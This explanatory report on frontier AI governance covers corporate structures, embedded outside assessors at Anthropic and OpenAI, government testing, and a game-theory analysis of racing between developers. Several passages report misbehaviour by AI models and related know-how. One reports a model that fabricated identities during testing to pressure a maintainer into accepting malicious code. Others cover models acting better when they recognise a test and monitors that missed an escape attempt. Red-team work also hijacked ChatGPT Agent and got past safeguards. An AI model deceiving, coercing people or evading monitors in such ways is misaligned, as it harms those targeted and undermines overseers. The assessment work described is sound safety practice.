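One serious argument for governing frontier AI this way is that everyone knows who is responsible. If a Gemini model caused a disaster, neither Kavukcuoglu nor Pichai could blame a trust or say that a nonprofit had approved the model. Another is that a chief executive with the founders' support can stop a training run in minutes, without waiting for part-time directors to review the matter.

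Large companies can also better afford to delay a model. Alphabet took in more than $100 billion in a single quarter of 2025, mostly from businesses that existed before Gemini, so it could hold back a model for a year without raising money from new investors. That does not mean it wants to. In the August message that announced the new leadership at DeepMind, Pichai told staff that "we have to accelerate all this work".

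Securities law is the strongest part of the case. Listed companies must tell investors who controls them, how their boards work and what serious risks they face, and investors can sue if the company misleads them. Anyone can find out how often Alphabet's risk committee met, while the contract that gives OpenAI's safety committee its powers remains secret. Lawsuits can also change governance. In 2025, Alphabet agreed to create its risk committee to settle a suit in which shareholders accused its leaders of exposing the company to antitrust liability.

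But securities law protects people who buy shares. A company can warn investors that its AI might cause serious harm and then release the model without having told them anything false. Shareholders generally have a case only if they or the company lose money, and that loss may come long after the harm to everyone else.

The larger weakness is that each of these companies can release a model without any outsider's approval, so the model's safety depends on the judgement of a few people who profit from it. The companies can also interpret their public promises loosely. In August 2025 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over its late safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. One of them, Lord Browne of Ladyton, warned in Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) of "a dangerous race" if leading companies treat such commitments as optional.

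Alphabet could fix part of this without changing anyone's voting rights. Its risk committee already has the access and can hire experts, so the board could also give it the power to halt a model, as OpenAI's safety committee can. Page and Brin could elect directors who would remove that power, but this would be hard to do unnoticed because Alphabet is a listed company.

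## Outside assessors inside the companies

Google's launch forum and OpenAI's safety committee rely mainly on what company staff tell them. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let small teams of outside researchers see more for themselves. An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who has continuing access inside a developer, not just access to test a single model. These teams can learn far more than earlier testers could, but the company can keep much of the evidence secret, and the teams cannot stop a training run or a release.

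### From testing a model to working inside the company

The most familiar outside check is a test of one model shortly before its release. OpenAI has supported such tests on early versions of its models since GPT-4. In September, METR (2026) described the conditions for its test of Claude Mythos 5.1, an Anthropic model. METR could use the model for 10 business days and read its reasoning. But most of the evidence came from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks (standard tests), answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR did the work unpaid and drafted the summary, which Anthropic could edit before METR approved the final wording.

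An auditor starts from a claim the company has made, so an audit can correct the company's argument, but the company chooses the subject. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic published a report on the risk that its models could cause a catastrophe by automating AI research, and METR checked the argument. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists some of the evidence, including five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. In May, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to change the public report along the lines the updated review anticipated.

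An embedded assessor can also look for problems that the company has not written about. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught July's attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm while only the company's staff are using it. The danger also depends on whether the company's monitors cover everything the model does and how staff respond to an alarm, which nobody can learn by questioning the model. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than usual.

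This argument is convincing about July. A tester with two weeks' access to a finished model would have had no reason to ask what happened after the June 27 alert. An assessor reading the monitoring records might have asked that week, although OpenAI's own staff saw the alert and let the test continue.

### Anthropic's terms for METR

In the September essay that urged the industry to slow down, Amodei promised to give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started to give this access to a team from METR. The team's six members use company equipment, office space and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six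 METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR publishes its own results. Anthropic cannot veto a report, but it can require narrow redactions. The company says it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. Evaluators are supposed to read the unpublished material and give the public their reasoned conclusions.

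Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture. It was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. These evaluators get less access than METR and have more limited rights to publish. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture fits this standard less well than METR because it has a commercial partnership with Anthropic to sell services built on Claude.

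Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR lacks independence and staff, and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated people at a client firm would normally have to stay away from the audit.

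The criticism about authority is right, because an AI company can send outside assessors away, while a bank can't do that to its examiners. The criticism about independence is only partly right. METR depends on Anthropic for permission to come back but not for money, since it announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. That funding should also allow it to hire more people.

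### OpenAI's four pilots

Altman promised on September 12 that OpenAI would give independent evaluators employee-like access too. On November 16, the company announced narrower agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that analyses their inner workings.

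The agreements differ a good deal from one another and from METR's terms at Anthropic:

| Assessor | What it does | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people assess risks, with employee-like access | Its own reports, minus what Anthropic redacts |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports, subject to redaction and to a special rule on what employees say |
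| METR at OpenAI | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date; a second study, of monitoring, is planned | Its own findings, subject to redaction |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Spends six weeks, from early December, reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | A report it edits itself, subject to redaction, with no results on models used only inside OpenAI |
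| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analyses models' internals to monitor and debug training runs | Some findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read their raw chains of thought. They can also see selected internal tests, many transcripts of earlier runs, and safety case documents. They may ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. OpenAI had to approve each person on the team, and it can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI provides computing, equipment, and a workspace.

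OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in September the company had listed time to fix problems before publication among its principles for assessors. A short delay is sensible when a finding would show attackers how to get past a monitor. But if the delay lasts until after a model's release, the finding comes too late to affect the release decision.

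Apollo's agreement has the most detailed rule about information learned in conversation. Apollo can't publish such information unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer said a monitor had been switched off for a week, for example, Apollo might verify this from the monitor's own records. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential. OpenAI also may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

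Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee who isn't on an approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with them, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, and that it expects its relationships with the assessors to deepen.

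Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought the four were good choices and was glad that OpenAI was doing this voluntarily. But he concluded that the agreements do not meet Altman's September commitment. He also thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work.

He is right on both counts. METR's first study covers the training of a frontier model, which outsiders have rarely been able to examine, and METR can set its own priorities within that run. But OpenAI chose the run, whereas an employee can end up looking into matters that nobody assigned.

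### What METR found at Anthropic

The most important result of the new access so far is METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's research has sped up. METR published the estimate on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work began on August 12, two months before Anthropic announced employee-like access. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

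Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the method in detail. Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic and studied the company's data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

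The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single scale. METR found that Anthropic's models had climbed this scale 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval does not capture all the uncertainty. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1, which would mean barely any acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR thought the gap could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

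METR combined this measurement with its other evidence and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment shared the central judgement.

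METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for most of it, perhaps 80%. If one simply splits the extra speed in that proportion, Anthropic would be working at twice its earlier pace with AI's help and about 1.2 times its earlier pace without it. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

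Evidence for some acceleration is fairly strong, but evidence for a doubling is weaker. The benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers, and many are becoming too easy to distinguish between the newest models. Real research involves choosing the right problem, which no benchmark in the index measures well. Still, Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, and that may matter more than whether the current figure is 1.5 or 2.

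### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, describing the redactions as aimed at information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The missing material includes important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, according to Bot Mutiny. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

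Anthropic's reason is good, because a detailed account of how AI speeds up research would help every competitor and worsen the race that Amodei complains about. But readers then have to trust METR, which says the public must rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. METR and Anthropic researchers were very unsure how to interpret much of the hidden evidence, so another expert might have drawn a different conclusion.

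The contrast with an earlier METR study is worrying. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. The report says that, apart from exceptions it identifies, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. As assessors learn more about how a company makes progress, they will see more that it has good commercial reasons to hide. One remedy would be to show the unredacted evidence to a second assessor or a government body and publish whether they agreed.

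Halfway through the study, Anthropic also dropped METR's planned check of how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR could tell the public that this had happened, but it could not finish the check or reach a conclusion.

### The August risk report

METR used the same access to review what Anthropic had already told the public. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up research substantially, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa compared this with the private version that METR read, in which the central estimate was just below two and Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up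 factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it was misleading in the same way as describing 197 accidents as "fewer than 200". Nobody outside the company could have noticed without seeing both versions, so catching it is the clearest benefit of the new access so far.

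METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models might have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days after the review, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research.

METR has also tested the systems that monitor AI agents inside the companies. One of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems, and METR reported several new vulnerabilities in March. In October it reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, which a METR employee carried out with someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They examined the system as it was on and before July 21, the day OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, and again found weaknesses. OpenAI says it has patched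 those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny.

### What an employee may tell an assessor

Documents rarely mention problems that everyone in the office knows about, so assessors need to talk to staff. Von Arx told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". Such conversations looked risky after OpenAI announced on October 9, before it signed the November agreements, that it had dismissed the safety researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni.

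OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on sensitive information. They dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he communicated with them. The Associated Press reported both accounts in October.

Either side could be right on these facts. A company has to protect model weights, security flaws and unreleased research, and it can't let each employee decide alone what to send outside. If the researchers ignored a clear procedure, OpenAI had grounds to discipline them even if METR used the information well. But if their work required them to discuss risks with METR and the rules were vague, OpenAI punished them for doing their jobs. To judge, an outsider would need to see the messages, the rules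 then in force and how OpenAI had treated similar cases. All three lost their jobs, a severe penalty if the dispute was mainly about how they shared the information.

The dismissals could also discourage employees from sharing information with assessors. An engineer who learns that a monitor missed an escape attempt may well decide not to tell METR, because three colleagues who worked on safety lost their jobs, at least one of them after talking to METR. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a writer who helps AI whistleblowers argued that the dismissals expose the dangers of leaving companies to police themselves.

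OpenAI's November rules make the boundaries clearer, and an engineer on the approved list should be safer than one who has to guess, but the company chooses who is on it. It would be better to let any employee speak privately to an assessor who has security clearance and agrees to keep trade secrets, with a promise that the company won't punish honest disclosures. METR evidently thought it could still do useful work at OpenAI, since it agreed to a new assessment five weeks after the dismissals.

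The law gives little protection to employees who talk to outside assessors. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or people with responsibility inside the company, but it does not list private assessors. Bank employees are better off, because a federal statute protects them when they report possible lawbreaking to a banking regulator.

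### Government testers in Washington and London

Governments were testing frontier models before embedded assessors began working inside companies. In August 2024 the US government body now called CAISI signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The UK AI Security Institute also tests models. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside testers of its o3 model, including both government bodies, had received early versions as well as the final release candidates.

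OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says this testing "led to concrete improvements in our systems". OpenAI gave examples in September 2025. CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for the user. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacked the AI could take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute tested the safeguards against biological misuse and sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. In response, OpenAI changed its software, its enforcement and the training of its filters.

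Anthropic reported similar benefits that month. Government testers found a way around its safeguards that was so general that the company redesigned them instead of patching a single vulnerability.

In these cases, the testers found problems the companies wanted to fix, and the companies fixed them with little effort and without delaying a major release for months. The agreements are voluntary and do not let either institute block a model. Government testers have an advantage over private ones because they have access to classified knowledge about weapons.

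Testing can also cause harm. During a test by the British institute, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. Bot Mutiny reports that the institute's investigations found no evidence of real-world harm. Assessors who handle dangerous models need containment as good as the developers', and preferably better.

The American body has also had changes in leadership. In April 2026, the newsletter Transformer reported that the body was about to get a new director, in an article headlined *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

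### Who is qualified to assess

Anyone can call themselves an AI auditor, as was once true of accountants. Two California bills introduced in 2025 tried to change that.

SB 813 would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI systems. An early version gave developers of certified systems some protection in injury lawsuits. The main attraction was that specialist organisations could revise their tests much faster than a legislature can amend a law. But developers could shop for the most lenient certifier. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade their mortgage securities, and many of the top grades proved worthless. If certificates also offered protection in court, developers would have even more reason to seek a lenient certifier.

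AB 1405, a more modest bill, would have created a state register of AI auditors, with rules on their independence and a way for people to report misconduct. Neither bill had become law by the end of 2025. SB 53, which did pass, requires large frontier developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a model's catastrophic risks, but it doesn't require developers to use them.

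Rules on independence would help with problems that assessors now handle on their own. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. This was reasonable, but a less careful assessor might not have disclosed the conflict. OpenAI includes disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods in its protocols. Transluce will describe its working conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which publishes minimum conditions for this kind of work. The developers are also planning an industry body that could certify auditors.

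Assessors need to be qualified as well as independent. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests are important alongside access, EconoTimes reported. An independent auditor who didn't understand reinforcement learning could read every record of a training run and still miss a problem.

### When a company ignores a finding

If a company rejects an assessor's advice, the assessor can usually make the disagreement public. METR did this with the August risk report, and its estimate of faster research led some people in the field to call for new regulation, NPR reported. Publicity hurts a company more when it has investors, customers and regulators to reassure, as Anthropic has had since its listing. A public disagreement may also give California's attorney general evidence for a case under SB 53 if a company has misled the public about catastrophic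 risk.

Assessors can also speak to legislators. Chris Painter, METR's president, gave written testimony to the US Senate in September on the Hugging Face attack and how to anticipate similar incidents. An assessor could also quit in protest, which would be a powerful signal the first time but would leave one fewer outsider watching the company. METR criticised redactions while acknowledging that its willingness to do so could affect its future access to companies, and the next assessor may be more timid.

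Outside assessors can't use publicity to put pressure on a company if their contract forbids it. Suppose Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests miss most of the deception in a model used only inside the company, and OpenAI keeps using that model to build its successor. Transluce could complain to its contact at OpenAI and then to executives, but it could not publish the result, because its agreement rules out publishing findings about internal-only models.

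It could, however, go to the Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive the complete, unredacted report. This is the best feature of Transluce's agreement, because Transluce has no power to act on what it finds, and the committee, which has no known staff of its own, badly needs the information. Together they could keep a dangerous model from reaching the public. Whether they could stop OpenAI from using such a model internally depends on a contract that OpenAI has not published.

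## Whether company structures withstand investors and rivals

OpenAI's nonprofit, Anthropic's trust and the contracts with outside assessors all depend on a company following rules it largely wrote itself. Many legal scholars doubt that a company can do this for long once the rules become expensive. Soon after Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023, Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School wrote that "even creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive". In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) treat this as the standard criticism of such structures and add one of their own.

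The standard argument is roughly that developers need other people's money because frontier models cost so much. On this view, whoever supplies money, computers or skilled labour gains power over the company regardless of its charter, and its directors come to favour profit. If the company resists these pressures and holds back, its rivals overtake it.

### The cost of staying at the frontier

According to Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's S-1, the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, but had committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal almost twelve years of revenue.

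With that much cash, and more coming in than going out in the first half of 2026, Anthropic doesn't have to please any particular investor in the short term. But it has to keep growing to pay for the computers it has ordered, and it would probably still owe most of that money if it withheld its best model for six months.

Investors can also attach conditions to their money. According to Ebrahim, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in late 2024 on terms that would turn the investment into debt unless the company became a more conventional business with no cap on profits. The 2025 restructuring removed the caps but kept the nonprofit in control, and two months later the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment.

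OpenAI and Anthropic have placed the tightest constraints on themselves, but they have also relied most on outside investors. Google is the main developer that doesn't need such investors, because Alphabet can pay for its own models, but it has no nonprofit or trust above it.

### Power outside the charter

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (*Harvard Law Review*, 2025) gives the fullest account of how suppliers and staff gain power. It introduces the term "superstakeholders" for employees and suppliers who have a large stake in a company's profits and also provide something it cannot do without. Unhappy shareholders can only vote, sue or sell, whereas an engineer can leave for a rival and a cloud provider can cut off access to its computers. Altman once told an interviewer that losing access to Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyse OpenAI.

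Young companies create superstakeholders because they have little cash and pay people in stock. OpenAI's valuation rose from $29 billion to $80 billion in about a year, so an employee's million dollars of stock became worth about $2.8 million, ignoring dilution. An employee with that much stock has good reason to prefer a risky product that might triple the stock's value again, whereas one paid only a salary mostly wants a stable employer. OpenAI's directors did not answer to shareholders when they fired Sam Altman in November 2023, but staff and Microsoft pressured them into reversing the decision. The article concludes that AI companies "may have solved for the wrong variable" by guarding mainly against shareholders.

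Investors, too, can gain power that founders never meant to give them. Fan and Nguyen describe how, when a struggling startup raises money at a lower valuation, the new investors can demand that earlier ones give up their preferred shares and can install their own board. Even a thriving company may have to make concessions. Under the charter that Fried and Reiter examined in spring 2026, some decisions by Anthropic's board could require approval from either 61% of the directors or the one director elected by preferred stockholders. The trust's four of seven seats amounted to 57%, short of that threshold. Anthropic had not published the agreement listing those decisions, so outsiders could not tell how much control the trust's majority gave it.

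Founder control is a strong defense against investors. Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, so they can ignore a fund manager who wants faster releases, but they still have to heed a hundred researchers who threaten to leave, or a chip supplier. Founders may also change their minds, and then the same votes protect them from anyone who wants to hold them to the original mission.

The *Harvard Law Review* article considers granting staff more shares if the company meets safety targets over three years, and fewer if it has accidents. Whoever measured safety would then set everyone's pay, and a danger that took ten years to appear would not affect it. Another idea is low-interest debt that converts into stock if the founders abandon the mission, which would dilute the holdings of shareholders who pushed them to do so. But the lenders would have to accept low returns for the sake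 of the mission, and there are probably not enough of them to cover even a small part of an $800 billion computing bill.

### How directors come to favour profit

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the phrase "amoral drift" and explained how a public company could lose its principles even if most of its shareholders were principled. Suppose a careful company's shares trade at $100, and a bidder who plans to drop the costly precautions offers $110. A shareholder with 1,000 of the company's billion shares dislikes the plan, but refusing to sell would not stop it and would cost her $10,000. She sells, and so does nearly everyone else. Directors who expect such a bid may drop the precautions themselves to raise the share price and keep their jobs.

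This mechanism hardly applies to OpenAI or Anthropic, because a bidder could not buy control of either from ordinary shareholders. PBC status also makes it harder for shareholders to sue directors for putting safety first. Fried and Reiter point out that OpenAI's charter goes further, freeing directors from any liability for following their duty to consider only the mission on safety matters.

Legal protection helps a director who already wants to say no, but Fried and Reiter give several reasons why OpenAI's current directors probably won't want to. OpenAI presumably chose them because it expected them to behave differently from the directors of 2023. If OpenAI abandoned a project, its engineers could take it to another company. The directors who also sit on the Foundation's board can spend its wealth on causes they care about, and that wealth grows with the company. Rivals have also caught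 up, so holding OpenAI back would do less good than it once would have. Even a director who worries a great deal about safety might find this last reason persuasive.

### Ben & Jerry's, Hershey and Novo Nordisk

Fried and Reiter's own criticism is that directors with a mission may do too much. Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker that Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever let a self-perpetuating board protect the brand's social mission, and for two decades the two sides settled their disagreements in private. In July 2021 the board announced, over Unilever's objections, that the company's Israeli licensee would lose its licence. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, several American states sold their Unilever securities, and Unilever's market value fell by more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. Unilever responded by giving the licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream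 permanently, which was the outcome the board had been trying to prevent.

They count Altman's dismissal as a second case, since it nearly destroyed OpenAI and many of its most safety-minded researchers later left. Two cases are not many, and Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. But both boards stood by their mission despite severe consequences, rather than drifting towards profit, and lost to people with more practical power. This suggests that dependence on others is a bigger problem than weak-willed directors.

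Some foundation-controlled companies have done much better. A charitable trust holds about 80% of the votes in Hershey, the chocolate maker, and a foundation appoints most of the directors of the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk. Both arrangements have lasted for decades. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* summarises research by Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen, which found that foundation-owned firms are fairly profitable. They seem to do best when the foundation's directors keep some distance from the managers but still think of themselves as owners. Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they lack that distance. Anthropic's trustees are more distant from management, but they serve one-year terms and have left frequently, so they may not feel much like owners.

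Fried and Reiter doubt that foundation-controlled firms such as Hershey and Novo Nordisk offer reassurance about OpenAI. The Hershey trust pays for a school and the Novo Nordisk foundation pays for medical research, so both want their companies to make money, whereas OpenAI's mission might require it to give up an enormously profitable product. Bosch, the German engineering group, separates money from control more thoroughly. A nonprofit holds about 94% of its equity without control, while another body holds 93% of the votes. But Bosch has almost no outside investors to disappoint. Foundations have kept companies out of bidders' hands for generations, but giving up very large profits is much harder.

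The Hershey case offers some support for relying on attorneys general. When the trust tried to sell the company in 2002, Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court to stop it, and the trustees gave up the sale. But blocking the sale was popular, because people in the town feared for their jobs. Fried and Reiter think the attorneys general who supervise OpenAI may lack the will, the means or the political influence to do the same. Ebrahim blames those attorneys general for not demanding more in 2025. He notes that when the health insurer Health Net stopped being a nonprofit in 1992, California's regulators made it transfer 80% of its equity to a charitable foundation.

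An official who negotiated an agreement can also loosen it. Fried told Fortune he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask for changes to the 2025 terms if its structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation.

### Whether companies keep voluntary promises

Concern for its reputation might lead a company to keep its commitments where the law does not require it to. For example, Fried and Reiter think fear of public criticism would make Anthropic's investors hesitate to overrule the trust in a real emergency.

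Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tested how far sixteen companies had kept eight public commitments made to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. These included testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers independently scored every company, agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and settled the rest with their co-authors. The team counted only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

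The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta each got 67%, and Apple came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero and the average was 17%. The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but the lower figure fits the individual scores. Only Google and the startup Inflection showed they had given their trust and safety teams adequate resources or authority.

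A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security. The researchers were sometimes generous, giving Meta credit for protecting children because of its work with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms hides some abuse. The scores also can't show what the companies would have done without making any promise.

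A bigger limitation is that most of these promises were easy to keep. Publishing a model's test results sacrifices far less revenue than withholding the model, so a high score is weak evidence of what a company would do with billions of dollars at stake. The evidence on more expensive promises is limited to individual cases. OpenAI did pause training in 2026, for weeks at a time. In February, the month it raised $30 billion, Anthropic weakened its own promise to pause. The Wall Street Journal reported, in a passage that Fried and Reiter quote, that Anthropic would no longer hold back a dangerous model if a competitor released one that was comparable or better.

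Bad reviews of Anthropic's risk management do not seem to have worried investors much. SaferAI, which grades AI developers, cut the company's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 for replacing measurable limits with vaguer ones, and to 1.7 a year later. According to the online essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, Anthropic's value then rose by more than $900 billion, though strong sales surely explain most of that increase.

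### A race between two companies

Anthropic's new pause rule makes its caution depend on what its rivals do. Mowshowitz reports that the company will not slow down alone and says in its S-1 that it would lose to competitors if it failed to automate its own research. OpenAI has likewise complained about the competitive disadvantage of pausing. Fried and Reiter expect that if only one or two companies have guardians, the others will rush to take any profits those companies give up.

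A simple example shows why this is so hard to escape. Two companies, A and B, each choose whether to be careful or to race, and each cares only about its own score:

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by being careful. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by being careful. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had been careful.

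A nonprofit or trust that forced A to be careful would not solve the problem. B would still race and get 4, A would get 0, and the public would still face the dangers of B's model.

Suppose instead that both companies are subject to a rule against racing. If p is the probability that someone detects a violation and F is the penalty, racing costs an average of p × F. Racing against a careful rival now yields 4 − pF instead of 3, and racing against another racer yields 1 − pF instead of 0. In both cases, being careful is the better choice only if

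p × F > 1

If inspectors catch 25% of violations, the penalty must be more than 4, which is everything a company could gain by racing alone. If they catch 80%, a penalty just above 1.25 is enough. Better inspection can therefore replace very large fines, though no penalty works if nobody can detect a violation.

Existing fines look tiny by this measure. If one point is worth $1 billion, California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is worth a thousandth of a point. Losing access to the European market might be a large enough penalty.

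### What the example leaves out

The most important omission is that a catastrophe could hurt both companies. Suppose it would cost each of them 20 points, and that its probability is 10% if one company races and 12% if both do. Subtracting the expected loss gives new scores:

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets −2, B gets 2 |
| A races | A gets 2, B gets −2 | A gets −1.4, B gets −1.4 |

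A now prefers to be careful if B is careful, since 3 is better than 2. But if B races, A still prefers to race, because the danger is already there and holding back would only add a commercial loss. The companies now need only good reason to believe each other, not a penalty. Outside assessors who could confirm that both were being careful might be enough. If a second racer raised the probability to 20%, each company would do better to be careful even if the other raced.

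However, the companies would have to agree about the danger. If B thought that racing alone carried only a 2% risk, it would expect 3.6 points from racing, so it would race and A would follow. A company also counts only its own losses, so even a well-informed one would take more risk than the public would want.

Real companies also face each other repeatedly, which can encourage caution. Suppose each company is careful until the other races, and then races forever. After every round there is a 50% chance of another, so they can expect two rounds on average. If both stay careful, each scores 3 points a round, or an average of 6 in all. A company that races from the start scores 4 in the first round and an average of 1 more after that, or 5 in all. With these scores, staying careful gives the higher total whenever the chance of another round is above one in three. Anthropic's conditional pause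 resembles this strategy. The strategy stops working if a company expects recursive self-improvement to give the winner of a single round a permanent lead, or if a rival can race in secret.

Fan and Nguyen propose amending corporate law to require every AI startup to have a safety committee on its board. No startup would then lose ground merely by having one. But the amendment would not require the committee to be careful, and its members would still depend on whoever elected them. It would also leave out Google, which is large enough to win the race. Tallarita thinks that good corporate governance can help for a while, but that governments should quickly accept that they will have to step in.

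## A standards body run by the developers

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body to write common safety rules for frontier developers, so that a company can be careful without falling behind less careful competitors. They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. The companies had hoped for federal supervision but now intend to go ahead without it.

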